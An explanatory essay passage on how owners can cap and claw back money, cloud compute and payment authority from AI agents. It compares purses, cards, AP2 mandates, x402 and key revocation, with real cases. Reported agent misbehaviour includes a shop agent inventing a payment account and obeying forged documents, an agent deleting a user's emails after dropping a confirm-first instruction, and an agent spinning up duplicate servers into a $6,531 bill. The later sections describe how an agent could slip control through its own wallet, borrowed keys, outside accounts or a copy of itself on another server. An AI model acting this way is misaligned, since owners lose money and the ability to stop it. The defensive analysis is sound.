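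| Method | What the agent holds | Who enforces the limit | Can the payee be fixed? | Can the purpose be fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purse | a capability to a purse | the purse | yes, with an intermediate object | only as far as that object can check it |
| Card number | a number that others can reuse | the issuing bank | yes, on some virtual cards | roughly, by type of shop |
| Card network token | a substitute number tied to the agent | the network and the issuing bank | yes, if the user's conditions name one | roughly |
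| AP2 | signed mandates | whoever checks them, and the payment method behind them | yes, if the user's terms name one | yes, as precisely as the terms describe it |
| x402 | a wallet key, or access to one | the wallet's balance, and any signing service in front of it | only by a signing service | no |

### Trials with real money

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was little more than a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the business started with about $1,000 and was worth less than $800 at the end.

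The steepest fall came after customers asked for metal cubes, and the agent bought a large number of them and sold them at a loss. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only said it would keep the request in mind. It gave discounts to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

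Anthropic had told the agent that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, but the balance never got that low, so the limit did nothing to reduce this loss of more than $200. The loss came entirely from decisions the agent was free to make. Some of the mistakes didn't involve spending, and a limit on outgoing payments doesn't prevent an agent from refusing a good offer or sending customers' money to the wrong place.

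A later trial at *The Wall Street Journal* went worse. In *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine*, Joanna Stern (2025) describes how reporters persuaded the agent to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 it had bought for "marketing purposes". Within a few weeks the business was more than $1,000 in the red. The newsroom set out to test the agent, so the trial is weak evidence of how often ordinary customers would try this.

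The reporters also forged company documents, including notes of a board meeting, and the agents running the shop accepted them. Capabilities and signatures are a good defence against this kind of fraud if the agent can't override them. A forged document might persuade an agent that its owner had approved another $500, but the forger couldn't put $500 in a purse or sign a mandate as the owner. The forger could still persuade the agent to waste money it already has.

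Anthropic's second phase, reported in December 2025, used newer models and gave the agent better tools, such as a record of what each item had cost. The shop expanded to other cities, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic said one of the most useful changes was simply requiring the agent to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer. Since the models and tools changed together, the results don't show how much each contributed.

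Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to approve or refuse requests, a role close to that of a KeyKOS keeper. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, and the shop gave away half as many items. But when the shopkeeper asked to treat a customer leniently, the chief executive agreed about eight times as often as it refused. An agent might not be a strict keeper for another agent, particularly if both run on similar models and are given the same arguments.

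A grantor can limit the losses from bad decisions by handing out money in smaller amounts. If the first shop had received $200 at a time, and a person had checked the accounts before each refill, the order for metal cubes might have used up one instalment, and the person would have had a chance to ask why. A limit on each payment also allows more time to notice a mistake, since an agent limited to $50 per payment needs at least 20 payments to spend $1,000. Both measures slow down a good agent, and they need someone who can tell a bad purchase from an unusual one.

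An agent can also cost its owner money without paying anyone. In the second phase, the shop's agents were ready to agree a price for a large quantity of onions to be delivered months later, until a member of staff pointed out that a US law from 1958 bans trading in onion futures. Signing the contract wouldn't have changed the shop's balance that day, so a purse would not have blocked it. If the agent has authority to make agreements, the owner may have to honour them with money from outside the purse.

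## Reclaiming compute and money from AI agents

A purse limits how much money an agent can pay out, but it doesn't undo what the agent has already started. When the agent's owner ends a task, the agent may still have an order on the way, servers running and subagents working. How much the owner can recover depends on what she gave the agent, because storage, compute and money behave differently when reclaimed.

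### A stock, a flow and a claim

Storage is a stock that isn't used up by use. When one program has used a page for a month, another can use it just as well, so an owner can take back all of the storage, as an operator does by destroying a space bank. The same is true of a disk rented from a cloud provider, although deleting the disk doesn't return the rent already paid.

An agent uses up compute as it runs. If it has used 40 of its 100 GPU-hours, its owner can withhold the other 60 but can't recover the 40.

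While $80 is in an agent's purse, the owner can move it somewhere else. Once the agent has paid a shop, the money belongs to the shop, and the owner can only ask for a refund or dispute the payment. A card payment can also be pending, which means the card issuer has set the money aside for an order but the shop hasn't collected it yet.

An agent can also turn money into compute by renting a server. If the provider bills at the end of the month, the server keeps adding to a debt after the purse is empty, and an owner who checks only the purse won't see that debt.

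### The order of withdrawal

An owner who wants to recover as much as possible should work in this order:

1. Stop refills, including any person or program that approves them.
2. Suspend the agent and everything it started.
3. Revoke their grants, such as gateway keys, cloud credentials, cards and payment mandates.
4. Collect the balances left in their purses and accounts.
5. Settle debts and decide what to do with unfinished work.
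6. Search for anything still running.

Reclaiming starts with stopping automatic refills, because they can undo the later steps. Fortune (2026) reports that a chief executive named Jenkins had set up the wallet that paid for his AI sessions to add $1,000 from his card whenever it was empty. He gave it little thought until he saw the total. Emptying the wallet to recover his money would presumably have triggered another $1,000 charge. Many of his staff had limits and needed approval to exceed them, but he had no limit.

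Suspending an agent comes before revoking its keys because a running agent that gets an error from a revoked key may try another key or ask a subagent to do the job. A suspended agent can't do this, and its saved conversation is a record of what it bought and started.

The owner needs a way to suspend the agent from outside. The accountancy body ICAEW describes how Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, had to switch off her Mac in February 2026 to stop an agent from deleting her emails. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it lost the instruction while working through a large inbox. This would not have worked if the agent had been running on a rented server.

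To suspend everything an agent started, its owner needs a list of what it started. In KeyKOS, a manager could stop a whole group of programs by cutting off the meter above them. An owner can do something similar by blocking a gateway key that all the subagents share, but a subagent with its own key from a provider will keep running.

The order changes if someone has stolen a key. The owner can't suspend the thief, so she should revoke the key immediately.

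Some agents have no grants of their own to revoke. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, points out that Amazon's coding agent Kiro uses the credentials of the engineer who launched it. Revoking those credentials to stop the agent would cut off the engineer too.

Whether to let an unfinished job continue depends partly on the remaining cost. If a job has used $45 of compute and needs $5 more to produce a result, the owner only has to decide whether the result is worth $5, because the $45 is gone either way. The search comes last because it can take days and suspended agents can't start anything new while it runs. The owner should keep her own access to the cloud account until the search is over, since the account's records are the easiest place to see what is running.

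### One agent with a $500 purse

Suppose an owner gives an agent a purse of $500. The agent spends $60 and gives three subagents $80 each, and they spend $50, $25 and $80. The agent also orders a $90 part, and the company that runs the purses issues a virtual card for it and sets the money aside. The agent and the third subagent have each rented a server at $1.50 an hour, which the provider bills to the owner's account afterwards. Both servers have been running for eight hours when the owner ends the task.

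She turns off top-ups, suspends the four agents and revokes their keys. Then she collects $110 from the agent's purse, $30 from one subagent's purse and $55 from another's, for a total of $195. The third subagent's purse is empty.

| Event | Collected | Set aside for the order | Owed for servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| She suspends the agents | $0 | $90 | $24.00 |
| She collects the balances | $195.00 | $90 | $24.00 |
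| After 1 hour, she shuts down the agent's server | $195.00 | $90 | $27.00 |
| After 20 hours, she finds and shuts down the subagent's server | $195.00 | $90 | $55.50 |
| She pays the provider | $139.50 | $90 | $0 |
| The shop agrees to cancel the order | $229.50 | $0 | $0 |

If the shop ships the part instead, she ends up with $139.50 and the part.

She can collect the $85 from the subagents' purses only if she holds capabilities to them. If the agent created those purses and never gave her copies of the capabilities, she cannot reach the money. She can avoid this by having a service she controls create every purse and keep a copy of its capability.

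Suspending the agents and revoking the keys didn't stop the servers, because a server started with a cloud key runs until someone shuts it down. The agent's notes listed its own server but not the subagent's, so the subagent's server ran for another 20 hours. If the owner hadn't found it, it would have cost $1,080 in a 30-day month, more than twice the original purse.

The limit on the purse didn't cover the servers because the provider billed a different account. A model gateway wouldn't have counted them either. Logan Kelly, writing on the blog of a company that sells controls for agents, points out that a limit on calls to AI models doesn't count the cloud resources an agent creates. The owner needs a separate limit in the cloud account, or a provider that charges the purse in advance.

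### How quickly a key stops working

When EROS reclaimed a page, every copy of its capability stopped working at once, because a single kernel checked them all. An online provider checks keys on many servers, so a deleted key may keep working on some of them after others reject it.

In each of ten trials reported in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026), the team created a key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The keys kept working for 8 to 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of about 16. Success rates also varied widely between trials, and one minute after deletion, 79 percent of requests succeeded in one trial and 5 percent in another.

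Ten trials can't establish the longest possible delay, and Leon acknowledges that more frequent requests might have found a longer one. The figures may also be out of date, because Google first closed the report without planning a fix but reopened it in May 2026 and gave it top priority.

Other keys stopped working much sooner. In Leon's tests, Google's newer keys for its Gemini models took about a minute, and its service account keys, which programs use to identify themselves, took about five seconds. Earlier research by Eduard Agavriloae found that deleted keys to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, kept working for four seconds. That was long enough to create new credentials with a deleted key, so an owner should check for new ones after revoking an agent's keys.

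An expiry date ends a key's access even if nobody notices a problem. A system can also require a subagent's key to expire no later than its parent's. But if the owner revokes the parent's key early, the subagent's key may still work until its own expiry date, unless the provider also checks the parent's key.

### Cards and orders already placed

A card payment normally has two stages. When the agent places an order, the card's issuer approves the amount and holds it (authorisation). The shop collects the money later (capture).

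A cancelled card can't authorise new purchases. According to Swan's *Cancel virtual cards*, cancelling a Swan virtual card immediately and permanently invalidates it and any physical or digital card attached to it. An owner who only wants to pause spending may prefer to make the card inactive. At Stripe, which also issues cards, a card's status determines whether it can authorise purchases, according to *The Card object*.

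Cancelling an agent's card doesn't cancel payments already authorised on it. Stripe's checks at authorisation include the balance, the card's status and the owner's spending controls (*Issuing authorizations*). The status and spending controls don't apply at capture, when the shop collects the money (*Issuing transactions*). Shops usually collect it within 24 hours, but hotels, airlines and car rental companies can take up to 31 days.

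Stripe can't cancel a hold before it expires, according to Stripe's *Issuing* FAQ, so the cardholder has to ask the shop to cancel it. If the shop does nothing, the hold expires after 7 days, or 31 for travel companies. In rare cases the shop can still collect afterwards. In the example, the $90 could be out of reach for a week, and even then the owner couldn't be completely certain of keeping it.

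A cancellation can also come too late for a full refund. Affirm, which lends money for purchases, can void or refund a customer's loan by cancelling the card that pays the shop. But Affirm's *Cancel a Card* warns against doing this after the shop has fulfilled the order, because the shop may collect the money and refund only part of it.

### Withdrawing a payment mandate

A signed mandate is harder to withdraw than a card because the agent holds the mandate and can present it to any shop it covers. The verification rules in AP2's *Agent Authorization* don't include a check for whether the user has since withdrawn the mandate.

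AP2 relies mainly on expiry. Its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* recommends that a mandate last only as long as the agent needs to finish the task, and the mandates in its examples last one hour. However, the expiry date is optional, and the documentation allows recurring payments, such as a monthly purchase for a year. It also recommends that the shopping agent provide a way to manage active mandates, but this is little help to an owner who no longer trusts that agent.

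The owner has two other ways to stop an AP2 mandate. She can block the card behind it, so that the payment fails even though the mandate is valid. She can also keep the agent's signing key in a service she controls and delete the key. This stops purchases made when the user isn't present, because the agent must sign each one with the key named in the mandate.

Other systems require the person to confirm a cancellation. *Cancel a Mandate*, from the payments company Acquired, covers mandates that let a business take payments from a customer's bank account. The customer cancels a mandate by confirming on a page that Acquired runs. An agent can't easily keep the mandate active against her wishes, but nobody can cancel it this way while she is asleep.

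Schrock (2026), in *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts*, argues that developers are defining signed authorisations for agents faster than ways to retract them. Schrock proposes a signed withdrawal statement that a shop could verify offline, though it would still have to reach the shop before the agent did. The proposal is one person's draft, and it addresses only how to prove that a withdrawal is genuine.

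### Which payments can be reversed

An owner whose agent paid by card can ask for a chargeback, in which the card issuer takes a disputed payment back from the shop. Eco reports that consumers keep this right for Mastercard's agent payments, and Mastercard promises a process to help clarify agent purchases that the cardholder doesn't recognise. A chargeback may fail if the agent stayed within the owner's conditions and the shop delivered what the agent ordered. AP2's signed mandates can be evidence for or against the owner in a dispute.

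A payment through x402 has no chargeback, so once the blockchain has moved the money, the owner depends on the seller to return it. Before that, she can make an unused authorisation fail by emptying the wallet or letting the authorisation expire.

| Grant | When new use stops after withdrawal | Can she recover what the agent has spent? |
|---|---|---|
| Google API key | after 8 to 23 minutes in Leon's trials | only if the provider agrees |
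| Newer Gemini key | after about 1 minute | only if the provider agrees |
| AWS access key | after about 4 seconds | only if the provider agrees |
| Virtual card | immediately, but shops can still collect for authorised orders | sometimes, by refund or chargeback |
| AP2 mandate | when it expires, or when she blocks the card or deletes the agent's signing key | depends on the payment method behind it |
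| x402 authorisation | when it expires or the wallet is empty | only if the seller agrees |
| Purse | as soon as she moves the balance out | only if the seller agrees |

### Bills that grew before anyone noticed

DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practise running the technology behind the internet. In May 2026, an agent asked to join so it could index the network, as Lan Tian recounts in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026). The agent mentioned that its AWS key would expire the following week.

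InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent used that key to set up equipment it had chosen for scanning the network at 20 gigabits per second, including five servers with 48 virtual processors each. It then reapplied the template for this equipment several times, which created duplicates. Its owner noticed a day later, when AWS charged his card $6,531.30. Members of the network estimated that a server costing $5 a month would have been enough.

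AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894, so the owner recovered about 71 percent of the money. That was more than most technical controls could have returned by then, but he had no right to the reduction, and other owners can't count on getting one.

This account comes from people who watched the agent, not from its owner. Lan Tian's post has sections on "gaslighting" the agent and wasting its outgoing traffic, so the members may have added to the bill. One member doubted that an agent had written the first message. The key's expiry date wouldn't have prevented the loss, since the agent ran up the bill well before then, and the servers would have kept running after the key expired.

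InfoQ also reports that attackers stole AWS keys from a three-person agency that normally paid $10 to $15 a month. They used the keys to run Anthropic's Claude models and spent $14,000 in one day. The agency had been experimenting with a chatbot on a cheap model and expected a bill under $100, but the keys gave access to every model. The attackers were people, but an agent holding the same keys could have spent the money just as fast.

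In both cases, the owners learned of the spending from their cards. AWS's billing data can be up to 24 hours old, and its budget controls use the same data. If the attackers spent the $14,000 evenly over the day, they spent $9.72 a minute. At that rate, a key that worked for 23 minutes after deletion would have cost another $224, while waiting a day for the billing data would have cost the full $14,000. In the earlier case of two agents that ran up a $47,000 bill over eleven days, the spending was also discovered late. Owners would probably save more by noticing sooner than by revoking access faster.

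Within minutes, AWS records a request to start a server or call a model, so InfoQ recommends alerts on those actions as well as on spending. It also recommends a separate AWS account for each agent's work, with rules that block expensive servers. A separate account makes the final search easier because everything in it belongs to that agent. This is probably the closest thing in cloud computing to a space bank, since the owner has one list of everything the agent rented there, though the list doesn't include anything it rented elsewhere.

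### Resources that no bank or meter counted

Every method so far withdraws something that the owner granted. But an agent can also earn money, open accounts with other companies or use computers that belong to somebody else. Suppose the agent with the $500 purse sells some of its work for $300, and the customers pay into a wallet whose key only the agent holds. If the owner empties the purse, the agent still has $300 and could use it to rent another server. Before that, it could have spent $800 in total without exceeding the purse's limit.

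The proofs for space banks and purses still hold here, because they cover only what comes out of a particular bank or mint, and the $300 came from elsewhere. The purse still limits how much of the owner's money the agent can pay out, but it no longer limits how much the agent can do.

Outside compute causes the same problem. In the AWS theft, the attackers' model calls counted against the agency's account, so any budget of their own would have shown no spending. An agent that used a stolen or borrowed key would also appear to spend nothing. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had queried an outside chatbot.

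An agent may ask people for resources. The DN42 agent's instructions prevented it from writing code in the registry, so it asked the network's administrators to register it. They refused and told it to read the registration guide. If a volunteer had set up the connection, the owner's AWS account would have had no record of it.

If an agent can copy its program and conversation to an outside server, suspending the original doesn't stop the copy. The copy needs a model, which it could access with another provider's key or run itself if the model's weights are public and the server is powerful enough. The owner can still revoke everything she granted, but she has no capability that lets her control the copy.

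### Network limits, identity checks and legal ownership

The most direct remedy is to restrict which computers the agent can contact. If it can reach only the model gateway and a few approved services, it can't open an account elsewhere or send its program to another server, so the owner has no outside accounts or copies to search for afterwards. Capability systems do this by default, since a process without a capability to the network can't use it.

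An agent that shops or does research needs to reach many websites, and some of them offer chatbots, accounts or storage. A list of approved sites doesn't control what the agent does on them. The owner can put an intermediate service in front of each site that allows only certain requests, but someone has to write and maintain that service. Any server the agent rents needs the same restrictions, or the agent could use it to get around them.

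Providers can also check who their customers are before renting out computers or opening accounts. If a provider requires a verified person or company, an agent can't easily become a customer on its own, and the provider has someone to contact. DN42's members took the simplest version of this approach by banning the agent and adopting a rule that only real people may participate.

An agent can pass an identity check if it has its owner's documents or keys, or if a person helps it. A stolen key also works, because the provider sees the real customer's account. Identity checks also depend on every provider using them, because an agent can use any provider that doesn't. Services that accept x402 payments may not require an account.

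Agents could have identities of their own, separate from their owners'. Singla proposes a scheme in which an agent carries a signed chain showing who delegated authority to it, without a central body that issues identities. This would help an honest provider find the owner and refuse an agent whose authority had ended. It wouldn't stop an agent that didn't present its identity, unless the provider required one. BIAN, a banking standards body, says that removing an agent from the lists of approved agents in an earlier version of AP2 meant a manual update at every payment processor. BIAN promotes its own protocol as the solution.

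Legal ownership helps with accounts that already exist. The law or an owner's contract with a provider could state that whatever an agent earns or opens belongs to its owner. A bank could then give the owner the balance of an account she had never used. An agent can't normally own property, so the account has to be in somebody's name, but that could be a stranger's or an invented company's.

She would have to know about the account before she could claim it. She can look for it in the saved conversation, the network logs and any emails confirming new accounts, which is another reason to suspend an agent before deleting it. Owning the money also doesn't help her if it is in a wallet and only the agent has the key, because no bank can move it for her. And if the law treats the agent's earnings as hers, it may treat its debts the same way, including the bill for a server she didn't know about.
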